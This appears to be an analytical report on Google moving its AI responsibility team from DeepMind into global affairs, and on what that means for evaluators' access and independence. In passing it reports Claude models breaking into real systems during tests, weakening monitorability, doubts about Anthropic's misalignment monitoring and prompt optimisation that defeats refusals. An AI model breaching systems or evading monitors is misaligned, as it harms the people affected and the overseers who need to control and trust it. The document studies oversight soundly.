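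Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. If Gemini gets a question about growing bacteria wrong, its reasoning may show whether it didn't know the answer or worked it out and then gave a false one. This evidence may be getting less dependable. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports signs from the institute's pre-release testing that several properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening.

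With access to a model's internals, evaluators can search for weaknesses more systematically. A program can calculate how each small change to a prompt affects the answer and keep adjusting the prompt until the model stops refusing. Evaluators can also fine-tune the model, or train it a little more, to bring out abilities it doesn't normally display. If a model fails a chemistry test but passes after a few hours of fine-tuning that didn't teach it the answers, it probably had most of the knowledge already.

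With access to unfinished versions of a model, evaluators can report a dangerous ability early enough for developers to address it without delaying the release. They can also compare versions to see when the ability appeared.

Training records help explain a result. If the test questions were in the training data, a high score may only show that the model remembered them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised in September 2026 that outside evaluators would help assess "training pipelines and processes" as well as finished models, in a pledge that Gyges (2026) quotes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*

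All this takes computing power, and permission to fine-tune a model is useless without chips to do it on. Even reading the records of past tests can be a huge job. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company scanned about 481 million transcripts of its models' activity after Claude models broke into real companies' systems during tests. It then used Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts the scan had flagged.

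Finally, evaluators can talk to developers. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. In an interview, an evaluator can ask about things a document's writer may not have known to include, such as why the developers dropped a test or which result surprised them.

### The staff's argument

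To get from a change of division to a missed threat, the staff's argument, as Blueprint for Free Speech relays it, needs roughly these steps:

1. Spotting a new risk requires knowing what developers are building.
2. Much of that knowledge travels informally inside a lab.
3. A new reporting line reduces informal contact, even if formal permissions stay the same.
4. The team will therefore ask worse questions and miss threats.

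Staff aren't known to have stated the steps of the argument that involve informal contact. Without those steps, King's promise of continued access would largely resolve the concern.

Evaluators benefit from knowing what developers are building. Casper and colleagues point out that auditors with information about a model's development can design tests that complement the developers' own. In July 2026, METR outlined the access that outside researchers might need to investigate an AI system after it had acted against people's intentions. Those researchers would start with a known incident, whereas King's staff have to look for dangers that haven't appeared yet, and the developers' plans are one of the few places they can get ideas about what to look for.

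But evaluators can find risks without knowing the plans. AISI found the unsanctioned actions while measuring how well Claude Mythos 5 could hack, though it needed a version without safeguards, and someone had to check what the model had done. Routine tests of weapons knowledge don't require much inside information either. The more accurate claim is that evaluators who know the plans find new risks earlier and depend less on luck.

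It is harder to establish how much of this knowledge people share informally, because no public account describes how King's staff used to learn about new versions of Gemini. Engineers normally keep records of code changes and training runs, so an evaluator with permission to read them could learn a lot without talking to anyone. Evaluators can also get a lot of information through formal requests. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic supplied five passages that it had removed from the public version of its report, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions.

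Records are hard to use because there are so many of them. A large lab may make hundreds of changes in a week, and a developer can tell a colleague in conversation which one matters. Evaluators also have to know that a document exists before they can ask for it.

Anthropic evidently thinks that evaluators benefit from ordinary contact with its staff. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team was getting "employee-like access" to close the gap between what evaluators and the company understand. Сизов (2026) reported in a Ukrainian news article, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, that six researchers received company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly on a par with those of Anthropic's own risk teams. According to Сизов, the company also encouraged its employees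 to share information with the researchers as they would with colleagues.

METR's researchers can now sit among Anthropic's staff even though they don't work for Anthropic. Someone in global affairs could just as easily sit beside the people who train Gemini, which weakens the claim that a new reporting line reduces contact.

Anthropic had to set this up deliberately, though. Otherwise, people tend to deal mostly with their own division, because they share meetings, mailing lists and deadlines. King's staff could keep all their system access and still miss a Monday meeting because the organiser invites only DeepMind staff. Google isn't known to have said where the team will sit or which meetings it will attend.

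Any loss of contact would probably be gradual. People who have worked together for years will keep messaging each other after one of them changes division. Contact would decline as they left and newcomers who had never met anyone in the other division replaced them. The first few months after the transfer may therefore look better than the following years.

Google has one advantage over Anthropic here because King's team already works for the company. Every outside organisation with access is another place from which secrets can leak. METR disclosed in 2026 that attackers had stolen a key it used for public models and had later probed its systems for weaknesses, although it believes they obtained nothing sensitive. Google would find it harder to cite the risk of leaks as a reason to deny its own employees access.

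Even if contact does fall, the team won't necessarily miss threats, and distance can sometimes help. In July 2026, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had entered real systems, and found three. In August, while gathering material for METR, it discovered relevant transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case from January. Anthropic's employees had all the access they needed but overlooked this case until they had to prepare the files for someone else. They were also the ones who knew where to find the files, so the discovery depended on their knowledge as well as METR's request.

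What a team finds depends on more than access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, stressed evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests. If King's specialists stay, they may make up for some lost contact by knowing what to ask for. This would be hardest when developers make a late change and there is little time to go through official channels.

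### A new tool added late in training

Suppose that 30 days before launch, Gemini's developers start training the model to fill in forms and place orders in a web browser. The team's CBRN tests have so far covered only written answers. With a browser, the model could approach dozens of suppliers for a would-be attacker who struggles to obtain materials. Evaluators need a new test with imaginary suppliers, which takes two weeks to build and run.

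An embedded evaluator, who works alongside the developers, hears about the tool on day 2 when an engineer mentions it in a meeting. An evaluator in another division might have a written right to be told about any new tool by day 3. Without that right, she might not learn about it until day 20, when she receives the next scheduled version of the model.

| Evaluator | Learns of the tool | Finishes the test | Time left before launch on day 30 |
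|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded with the developers | Day 2 | Day 16 | 14 days |
| Separate, with a right to notice | Day 3 | Day 17 | 13 days |
| Separate, with scheduled versions only | Day 20 | Day 34 | None; four days late |

In this example, a simple rule removes nearly all the disadvantage of being in another division. A shared system could do the same by messaging the evaluators whenever someone adds a tool to a training run. This is the strongest argument for Google's view that the team can do its work from global affairs.

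The rule works only if the developers recognise that it applies. If Gemini could already search the web, they might regard ordering as an improvement to an existing tool and not notify anyone. The embedded evaluator could still hear about it by chance and realise why it mattered. A rule that covers every such case would be difficult to write, especially for newer risks. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) observes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Nobody can yet list all the changes that an evaluator testing for this should be told about.

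An embedded evaluator might also fail to ask what Gemini might order. She could miss the meeting, or could have spent so long with the developers that she shares their view of the browser as a harmless convenience. The first person to ask could then be the one who receives the model on day 20.

### What METR learned from unpublished material

Anthropic argued in its August 2026 risk report that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR assessed that argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report, which contained examples omitted from the public one.

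Those examples led them to think Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They still thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and they gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Someone who read only the public version could have agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but trusted its monitoring too much, which would become a serious mistake as the models improved.

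The case supports the staff's worry that evaluators can go wrong if they see only what a company chooses to present, but it doesn't show that evaluators need informal contact. Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as "relatively lightweight" and did not have the employee-like access that Anthropic announced that month. They changed their view of an important safeguard after reading a document. King's staff could read such a document from any division if DeepMind gave it to them.

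METR had more information when it reviewed another part of the same risk report, on AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic gave it the private report and extensive other data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

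*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of a report by Anthropic. In the public version, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI that fell short of doubling the pace of its research. The private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was a factor of just under two, and although it thought this was probably too high, it considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. The public statement was defensible, but it gave readers little idea of how close the estimate was to two.

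Giving evaluators access can also lead a company to correct its public reports. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR expected the company to revise the public version.

People without access may still be unable to check such findings. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it on the grounds that it could help competitors. Anthropic allowed METR to disclose the removal, so readers at least know that the conclusions rest on evidence they can't see.

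All of these reviews concern Anthropic, and no comparable arrangement at Google is publicly known. Google has worked with METR, though, on the pilot study behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), in which Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI also took part. The study assessed the risk that AI agents used inside these companies might escape their control.

### How to tell whether Google has kept its promise

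Google could show that King's team has kept its access by publishing ordinary figures. The simplest is how long the team waits to test a version of a model after asking for it. If that wait grew from two days in the spring of 2026 to ten days a year later, staff would have been right to worry, even though Google could still truthfully say that the team had access.

The number of versions the team tests before each release would also be informative, especially if Google counted those without safeguards separately. A team that used to test five versions and now tests only the last one has lost most of its chance to find a problem early. Google would have to report the test dates as well, because testing five nearly identical versions in the final week would be little better than testing one.

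Other useful figures include the share of requested computing time the team received and how many days' notice it had of new tools or training methods. Conversations are harder to count, but the team could record how often developers answered its questions in time to affect a test. Google would need to publish the same figures for the months before September 2026, since nobody outside the company knows how good the team's access was at DeepMind.

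Publishing these numbers would reveal very little about how Gemini works, so trade secrecy would be a weak reason to withhold them. But they would measure access, and a team with plenty of access can still overlook a threat. To get closer to the staff's real concern, Google could report how often the team learned of a new ability only after it had finished testing the model.

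## Independence from developers and from corporate interests

Evaluators have to report the dangers they find, and staff feared that this would become harder in global affairs. Whether they were right depends on whom the team needs to be independent of, because the move takes it further from developers but closer to Google's corporate interests.

### Independent of whom?

The people who build Gemini have the most obvious interest in the results of its safety evaluations. After months of work on a model, they may not want to hear that it could help someone poison people, and an evaluator who has lunch with them every day may not want to tell them. Others also profit from the release, including Alphabet shareholders and the executives whose careers depend on Gemini. Google's lobbyists can accept a delay, but they need to be able to tell governments that the company's products are safe.

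No internal team can be independent of the company as a whole. Google pays King's staff whichever division they are in, and it can move or disband the team at any time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper on outside assessment, sets a much stricter standard for auditors, who should have no direct financial stake in the companies they assess. Even outsiders can find this standard hard to meet, since many experts on advanced AI own shares in the companies that develop it.

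| Independence from | In DeepMind | In global affairs |
|---|---|---|
| The people who build Gemini | Limited, because the head of the lab was in charge of both groups | Better, because Pichai is the first executive they share |
| Those who profit from its release | Weak, because the lab is judged on its models | Somewhat better, because the division has no model to ship, though it has the same shareholders |
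| Those who defend Google before governments | Partial, because the lab had its own policy staff | Weak, because they work in the same division |
| Google as a whole | None | None |

The comparison rests on the organisation chart, which can mislead. A team's real independence depends on who controls its work from day to day.

### Who controls the team's work

A manager can influence research by choosing what gets studied, and this is the hardest kind of interference to detect from outside. Suppose the team wants to spend next year studying whether Gemini makes lonely people lonelier, but the head of the division asks for a study of how it helps pupils with mathematics instead. The mathematics study may be honest and useful, but the team would have no findings about loneliness for anyone to suppress.

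Budgets can have a similar effect. A good CBRN test may require biologists to spend weeks judging a model's answers. If a manager cuts their funding by a third, the results the team reports will still be true, but they will probably cover fewer scenarios.

Pay and promotion can affect people's judgement even when no one gives an order. An evaluator whose manager welcomes reassuring results more than alarming ones will notice the difference by the next annual review. This could happen whether the manager has to ship Gemini or defend it to a senator.

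Publication matters most when managers inside the company ignore a finding. King's promise of support doesn't settle who may block a paper.

The last control is the right to take a finding to Alphabet's board without permission from the managers it would embarrass. Some board members sit on Google's AGI Futures Council, so the council may offer a route to the board, but Google isn't known to have given King's team the right to use it.

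Google hasn't published who holds these controls over the team, or who held them at DeepMind. The staff had good reason to worry if Walker holds all of them, but the move may barely affect the team's independence if his division provides only office space and payroll while someone else approves its studies and promotions.

### The conflict of interest in global affairs

Critics argue that the team's findings can embarrass global affairs, a division that lobbies, so managers there have a reason to soften or delay them. In their view, DeepMind put less of this pressure on the team, so the move makes it less independent.

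Many findings would not embarrass lobbyists. If evaluators find a problem and developers fix it before launch, a lobbyist can present this as proof that Google's testing works.

A manager who has a reason to soften a finding won't necessarily do it. Walker's reported responsibilities include legal, risk and compliance matters, and a compliance officer has strong reasons to want bad news early, because a result that Google buried would look far worse in court than one it acted on. Some lawyers, however, would prefer that nobody wrote the result down.

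A company can lose money by learning about a problem too late. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) reports that Alphabet's shares lost 9% of their value, or about $100 billion, after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. A sensible head of global affairs would want evaluators who prevent such mistakes. But everyone could see those mistakes at once. Google would be much less likely to lose money over a slow increase in loneliness among its users, so managers have less reason to want to know about it.

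The claim that DeepMind put less pressure on the team is the hardest to support. Tom Lue's group there had already combined policy and safety governance, and DeepMind staff weren't free to say what they liked in public. Wilkins (2026), in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, relayed a Washington Post report that many employees at the London lab had signed a non-disparagement clause as a condition of employment. One of them told the Post that even if Google couldn't enforce the clause, its purpose was "to basically intimidate people".

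The clause lasts for life, according to Breese (2026), in *‘Nice face of the devil’*, an interview with the former DeepMind engineer Sofia Liguori. In early November a Google executive told UK staff that the company would not enforce it against people who criticise Google after leaving. That assurance doesn't protect an evaluator who wants to keep her job. But Breese describes the agreement as one that Google employees sign, so it probably restrains people in global affairs as much as those in DeepMind.

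Global affairs still has more to defend than DeepMind did, because it represents the whole company. A government that is suing a company over its search business can also write its AI rules, so the people who manage that relationship have more to lose from an awkward study. The critics are probably right that political pressure on the team has increased, but they may be overestimating how free the team was at DeepMind.

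### Leaving the division that has to ship Gemini

The comparison has to include commercial pressure as well as political pressure, because DeepMind builds Gemini and was badly behind with it. One of its engineers told Nolan about working 60-hour weeks "for quite a long time" to catch up. Axios quoted an August memo about delivering Google's plans for Gemini with "absolute intention and velocity". An evaluator who asks for another month will be unpopular with colleagues under that pressure.

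Schuett argues that, in general, researchers and engineers have strong incentives to release models quickly, so when they also evaluate those models they may play down worrying results, "consciously or not". He expects even more pressure when a company has promised to pause if its safeguards are inadequate, because a pause would be so costly that the people involved have a strong incentive to conclude that the safeguards are fine.

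By this reasoning, the transfer removed a conflict of interest, because King's staff can now recommend a delay without causing their own division to miss a target. When Google moved other responsible-AI researchers into DeepMind in 2024 to bring them closer to the models, it presumably accepted that they would face more pressure to meet the division's targets.

The counterargument is that global affairs has its own conflict of interest. Which conflict does more harm depends on the finding. Pressure to release a product is strongest just before launch and affects whether developers fix a problem or dispute it. Political pressure lasts all year and is more likely to affect which subjects the team studies, how it words its conclusions and when it publishes them.

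The team's CBRN testing could therefore become more independent, because a lobbyist gains little from releasing a dangerous model on time and would have to face legislators if something went wrong. The outlook is worse for the team's research on chatbots and mental health. Google's safety framework sets no threshold for most of those harms, so studying them seldom stops a release. Such research works mainly by persuading people, often in public, where global affairs has the most reason to interfere.

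Nor has the team escaped DeepMind's pressure altogether, since it still depends on the lab for chips and developers' time.

### What auditors would require

Internal auditors also check their own employer, examining whether it manages its risks properly. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body, bases independence on accountability to the board, adequate resources and freedom from interference.

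Medway Council, an English local authority, has published detailed rules for keeping its internal auditors independent. The board approves the auditors' plan and budget, asks whether anyone has restricted their work, and occasionally meets their head without senior managers present. Several of these controls remain unclear for King's team. The Chartered Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's British body, warns that a company whose auditors lack independence risks getting "sanitised" reports.

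Auditors would probably see some merit in the team's departure from DeepMind. In guidance on an earlier version of its standards, the IIA explained that auditors who report within another part of a company are not independent of that part. King's evaluators reported within DeepMind while they tested its models, and they have now left the division they examine. But they still have no known reporting line to the board, and their new division has a stake in their findings even though they don't test that division.

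King's team has a different job from auditors, so it would be unfair to fault Google simply because the team doesn't meet a standard for them. Schuett explains the difference with a common model of risk management, in which developers make the product and have the main responsibility for its risks. Risk specialists help the developers and challenge their decisions, which is roughly what King's team does. Internal auditors are independent of both groups and tell the board how far it can trust the others' reports. For example, if King's evaluators reported that Gemini is safe enough, an auditor might find that their method for deciding this was flawed.

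Schuett argues that AI developers need such auditors because board members work part-time and depend on executives for information, and executives may tell them only what they want to hear. Auditors could attend meetings and read documents to find out whether a company follows its safety framework in substance or only as a formality. Staff could also take concerns to them in confidence. For example, if an engineer thought a model was showing early signs of seeking power, and the research lead threatened to fire the engineer for speaking up, an auditor could take the case to the board without sending secrets outside the company.

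He doesn't think an audit team would solve everything. Senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors who are supposed to be independent of them, and few people know enough about both auditing and AI. An auditor who doesn't understand why a test is too easy won't be much use, even if they report directly to the board.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) recommends keeping auditors separate from safety teams as well as product teams, and protecting them from incentives tied to a model's release. It also recommends that people who helped design a safeguard wait some time before auditing it. The wait would be a problem for King's staff if Google made them auditors now, because some may have advised on the safeguards they would have to audit.

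Gomez and colleagues also warn that an audit of governance can miss what happens in practice. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit agency Equifax had risk registers and written incident procedures, but it had not fixed a known weakness in its software. A board could likewise approve good rules for testing Gemini while nobody checked whether the tests worked.

Published policies suggest that few AI companies use auditors in this way. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave seven of twelve companies a score of zero for internal audit. Microsoft scored highest, at 50%. Only OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver scored above 25% for having a board risk committee with explicit responsibility for AI safety. The scores cover only what the companies' frameworks describe, so they may miss some existing practices. Alphabet, for example, has a board audit committee and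 internal auditors, as large listed companies usually do, but it is not publicly known whether those auditors ever examine the testing of Gemini.

### The Columbia board's proposal

NASA, the US space agency, faced a related problem after it lost the space shuttle Columbia. A piece of insulating foam hit its left wing during launch in January 2003, and the shuttle broke apart on its return on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts. Engineers wanted pictures of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers didn't obtain them.

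In its report that August, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA's culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam. Shuttle programme managers had to keep to a schedule and a budget, and they could also waive technical requirements. The board proposed giving the sole power to grant waivers to a separate technical authority, which would also set the requirements and check independently that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund the authority directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost.

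The board's position gives some support to Google's reorganisation. The board wanted to take technical judgements away from people working to a deadline, and it accepted that the new authority would stay inside NASA. King's team has similarly moved from the division with the deadline to the central company.

But the authority was meant to have power as well as independence. Raising an alert threshold that a model has passed is a bit like granting a waiver at NASA. Under the Columbia approach, only evaluators with no stake in the launch could raise the threshold, and developers would have to persuade them to do it. Google hasn't announced any such power for King's team.

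The board also wanted engineers to run the authority, and it did not suggest putting them in NASA's congressional relations office, which would be the nearest equivalent to global affairs. That office would have had no launch schedule to meet, but it would have had strong reason to assure Congress that the shuttle was safe.

NASA had detailed requirements for the shuttle, and foam that hit the wing plainly violated them. But tests for dangerous AI are much less settled, so an authority at Google would often have to decide what the requirement should be. This makes it more important to choose good people and gives developers more room to argue with them.

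### A failed campaign inside DeepMind

Alex Turner's experience suggests that working at DeepMind didn't protect ethical commitments very well either. In April 2026, Google agreed to let the US Defense Department use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose, Nolan reports. Turner, the safety researcher who resigned in June, wrote on X that he had spent two months trying to prevent the deal and called its terms "shameful" (Fortune, 2026).

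During his campaign, Turner wrote a 25-page proposal for limits on military and surveillance contracts, with a review body to advise on them (*Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner, 2026). Google Cloud, which sells such contracts, would have two of its seven seats, and members would stand aside from their own deals. Executives could overrule the body, but Google would have to disclose this in a yearly report to its AI staff. Turner also wanted the body to be able to take disputes to Alphabet's board, although he included this partly so he could give it up in negotiations.

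In early April, Turner sent the proposal to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior members of DeepMind's policy staff assess it. They referred him to their own staff, who liked the idea but expected a reply to take months. Later that month, news broke that Google had signed the contract. Turner says that nobody ever told him what the policy staff thought of the proposal, and that the contract's ethical language was not binding.

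This was a failure of the lab's own channels. Turner had reached the head of DeepMind directly, and his proposal stalled with DeepMind's policy staff long before Google moved anyone to global affairs. The lab's leaders had already helped loosen the rules. In February 2025 Hassabis co-wrote the announcement of new AI Principles that no longer ruled out work on weapons and surveillance. Walker had overseen the original principles, so it would be too simple to attribute the change to lawyers overriding scientists.

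According to Turner, Hassabis doubts that a governance board would do the right thing in a crisis and prefers to have trusted people present when decisions are made. Turner replies that those people would face the same crisis while their shares, friendships and self-image all depended on the company. Turner tried to design a process that would rely less on anyone's courage. Giving evaluators the right to take findings to the board would also reduce that reliance.

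Some of his evidence is more favourable to Google. He reports that the company stopped bidding for a drone contract after an ethics review, and he takes this as a sign that its reviews sometimes affect its decisions. DeepMind also tolerated considerable open dissent. More than 125 colleagues endorsed a message he posted internally, and about 250 signed his petition within a day or two. Colleagues like these could give courage to an evaluator with a worrying result, but there might be fewer of them in a department of lawyers and lobbyists.

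Turner published his essay on 15 July, so he wasn't responding to the responsibility team's transfer. He is one former employee describing a campaign that he lost, and he couldn't see what executives said to one another. The dispute was about a contract under heavy political pressure, and he doesn't claim that anyone at DeepMind altered a safety evaluation. His account weakens the idea that the lab was protected from Google's interests, but it is poor evidence of how much pressure King's evaluators felt there.

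### One finding, four reporting lines

Suppose evaluators discover, ten days before a launch, that a new version of Gemini refuses short questions about a dangerous pathogen but gives useful help in one of every 20 long conversations. Developers need three weeks to repair the safeguard, so waiting for the repair would delay the launch by 11 days. In the same month, Google is trying to persuade legislators that companies' own testing makes a new law unnecessary.

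If the evaluators report to the head of the lab and find a problem in very long conversations, he will understand it quickly and can put engineers on it that afternoon. But if he delays the launch to fix it, he will have to explain another missed deadline. He may be tempted to decide that few people have such long conversations, launch on time and finish the repair afterwards.

The head of global affairs would lose very little from an 11-day delay, and might even insist on one if his lawyers advised it. But he can't give orders to the lab's engineers, and the finding undermines what his staff are telling legislators. He may want to hold back the report until after the vote, or to describe the result as a refusal rate of 95%, which would be true and would reassure most readers.

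The chief executive could order the delay and publish the report. But he is responsible for both the launch and the lobbying, which gives him two reasons to hesitate. Because he runs a very large company, the finding may also reach him as only two lines in a summary that the lab and global affairs have already agreed on.

A board committee could overrule him, and its outside members would have less to lose from a delay. The choice of members would matter because Google's co-founder Sergey Brin sits on Alphabet's board and, according to Nolan's sources, is very hands-on with the company's AI work. Even a well-chosen committee might not meet within ten days, and its part-time members would need someone to explain why one conversation in 20 is a lot when hundreds of millions of people use Gemini.

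Google could use more than one of these reporting lines. The evaluators could send the same page to the head of the lab and the committee's chair on the same day. The lab could start the repair at once, and anyone who later wanted to emphasize the 95% would know that the committee had already read about the other 5%.

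## Google's earlier moves of its responsibility teams

Google had moved its responsibility staff several times before 2026, sometimes closer to the people who build its models and sometimes into central departments. If distance from developers makes evaluators worse at finding dangers, signs of this might have appeared after some of those moves.

### The Responsible Innovation team

In 2018 Google set up a Responsible Innovation team to check whether its projects complied with its AI Principles. The team was one of three groups in a review structure and handled daily operations and initial assessments, according to Nextgov's *Google Created a ‘Responsible Innovation Team’* (2018). Kent Walker, whose division took in King's team eight years later, announced the structure. Google had completed 100 reviews by then, the technology site WinBuzzer reported, and Walker said most of the cases were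 in line with the principles.

Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) says the company moved the team that year into its Office of Compliance and Integrity "for more centralized governance across all Google product areas". The technology news site BTW Media places that office in global affairs, so Google apparently had AI reviewers in the division well before King's team arrived. It isn't clear where the reviewers worked before 2022, or whether the move took them further from developers.

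Central reviewers could still restrict what developers did. In 2022 they examined Imagen and Parti, two models that generate pictures from text, and saw that people could use them to make deepfakes (realistic fake images of real people) or violent and pornographic pictures. Google blocked the models from generating people, even in internal tests. Employees who tried them were disappointed, since similar models from other companies had no such limit. Researchers then created 20,000 artificial faces to test whether existing software could block photorealistic ones. The software worked well enough for Google to allow pictures of people without realistic faces. Google still did not release Imagen to the public, partly because the model tended to produce people with lighter skin.

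This is Google's own account of a success, and it doesn't specify whether the review came before or after the move to the compliance office. Deepfakes were also a well-known danger by 2022, so the reviewers didn't need inside knowledge to think of them, but King's staff might need it to spot a newer danger.

### The split of January 2024

Google's *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023) reports that the company carried out more than 500 reviews that year, over twice as many as the year before. The review team had about 30 people, so this was roughly 17 reviews each, though other staff helped.

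In January 2024 Google split its Responsible Innovation team. Wired first reported the split, and BTW Media and Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team* repeat its account. About 90% of the staff, or about 27 people, moved to trust and safety, a group in global affairs that combats abuse of Google's services. The other three or so stayed in Responsible Innovation. Jen Gennai, who had founded and led the team, had just left suddenly, and its lead ethics specialist, Sara Tangdall, left the same month.

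Employees doubted that Google could keep its promise to develop AI responsibly, and they didn't know how reviews would work from then on. Google spokesperson Brian Gabriel replied that the change would bring responsible AI into the company's established trust and safety work and strengthen it across Google. He declined to explain how the team's work would continue.

Google's answer in 2026 was similarly general, but the staff's fears were different. The reviewers in 2024 already worked in global affairs and stayed there, so the split isn't evidence of what happens when evaluators leave the lab that builds a model. But Google broke up that team within two years of moving it to a central department, so its place there didn't protect it. Google could likewise spread King's 90 people among other groups in global affairs.

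Digital Watch adds that most teams at Google didn't have to consult Responsible Innovation, whereas Google's 2023 report says it reviewed all generative AI projects. Both could be true if review was mandatory only for generative AI. When consultation is voluntary, reviewers depend on developers to come to them, and developers are more likely to consult people they know.

### What followed the split

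Gemini failed publicly the following month. When users asked for pictures of German soldiers from the 1930s, it produced no white soldiers, according to Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures*. Google stopped Gemini from making pictures of people and asked trust and safety staff to stand by over a weekend to help fix it. Google was also cutting fewer than 10 jobs from a trust and safety group of about 250, according to The Star's *Google trims jobs in trust and safety* (2024).

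The split is unlikely to have caused the failure, because Google had probably done most of the work on the feature before January. The failure also came from an attempt to be responsible. Image models tend to produce stereotypes, so Google had adjusted users' prompts to make the pictures more diverse. Its reviewers had worried about stereotypes since at least 2022, but either nobody asked how the adjustment would affect pictures of the past or nobody acted on the answer. King's staff fear missing questions like this one, though no public account shows whether closer contact with developers would have helped.

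Trust and safety gradually came to represent the work publicly. In January 2023, Gennai and Marian Croak, who led Google's responsible AI researchers, had introduced the company's annual report in *Responsible AI* (Croak and Gennai, 2023). After the split, Laurie Richardson, the head of trust and safety, wrote the foreword to Google's *End-to-end responsibility* (2024), published in May. That document described a new team that looked for unexpected problems in AI products, probably the Content Adversarial Red Team. Centralisation may therefore have strengthened at least one kind of testing.

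It is less clear what happened to the old reviews. By February 2025, executive reviewers were examining test results and remaining risks before deciding whether to approve a launch, according to Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025). It is not publicly known whether anyone from Responsible Innovation still advised them.

### The move into DeepMind in April 2024

In February 2021 Google put several teams of responsible AI researchers under Marian Croak. *Google’s A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn* (Grant and Bass, 2021) described the move as an attempt to stabilise the teams. The researcher Timnit Gebru had recently left after a dispute with the company. One member of the ethical AI team complained of being among "the last to know about a massive reorganisation", according to Silicon Republic's *Google VP Marian Croak named head of responsible AI research*.

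In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Brain, its other main AI lab, but left responsible AI work in Google Research, as Fortune (2023) reported. A year later Pichai moved Research's Responsible AI teams into DeepMind to bring them closer to the models.

King's staff made much the same argument in 2026. Google had tried the more distant arrangement for a year and then given it up, which suggests that its managers thought distance had drawbacks. But Pichai moved model-building teams from Research to DeepMind at the same time, so the responsible AI teams may simply have followed developers they already worked with.

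The announcement came about two months after the problems with Gemini's generated images. In it, Google said it needed to be the best at "deploying accurate, trustworthy, and transparent AI products". Pichai didn't mention the images or name any risk that the teams had missed while they were in Research.

### Whether King's team came from Google Research

King's team is probably not the one that moved from Research in 2024, though some of its members may have come from there. DeepMind already had responsibility staff. TIME reported in 2023 that Lila Ibrahim, the lab's chief operating officer, led its responsibility and governance work. That year DeepMind researchers also proposed an early warning system for dangerous abilities in AI models. In April 2024, the month of the move, the lab published a study of the ethics of AI assistants, which must have been under way before the newcomers arrived.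 Both halves of King's work, the tests for dangerous abilities and the research on users, therefore seem to have started at DeepMind.

The team sizes don't match either. Croak's researchers and Gennai's reviewers together numbered more than 200 in 2022, according to Jana's *Lift as you lead* (2022). If about 30 of them worked for Gennai, Croak had around 170, nearly twice as many as King. Croak herself may not have moved to DeepMind. NCWIT's undated biography, *Marian Rogers Croak*, gives her a later title at Google and doesn't mention DeepMind.

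Public records don't track individual members, but little evidence suggests that Google moved one team into DeepMind to bring it closer to developers, then moved the same team out two years later. That doesn't make the 2026 transfer less disruptive. If most of King's work developed inside DeepMind, her staff may have relied on contact with its developers for longer than the people who came from Research.

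### Google's reasons for opposite moves

| Date | Staff | Destination | Google's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Responsible Innovation | Office of Compliance and Integrity | More centralised governance |
| January 2024 | Most of Responsible Innovation | Trust and safety | Stronger responsible AI work across the company |
| April 2024 | Research's Responsible AI teams | DeepMind | Closeness to where Google builds and scales models |
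| September 2026 | King's AI responsibility team | Global affairs | Bringing responsibility teams closer together |

Google could want some teams near its models and others near each other without contradicting itself. Pichai's April 2024 memo contained both ideas, because it also mentioned that other responsibility teams had joined trust and safety. The following month, Google said it assessed risks once for a model and again for each product that used it. Under that arrangement, it makes sense to test a model's knowledge of nerve agents beside its developers, since that knowledge comes from training. A chatbot's effect on lonely people depends more on the product and its users, so trust and safety could be a good place to study it.

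King's team does both kinds of work, and Google moved both together. Google's reason for the 2026 move suits the research on users fairly well, but for CBRN testing it conflicts with the reason Google gave in 2024, unless something changed in between. Google might argue that its procedures had matured, though it isn't known to have said so publicly. It published its first Frontier Safety Framework a month after the 2024 move, and evaluators with written procedures may need less daily contact with developers. In February 2026 Google described its responsible development approach as "now fully embedded" with research and product development, and six months later it announced that King's team would leave the lab.

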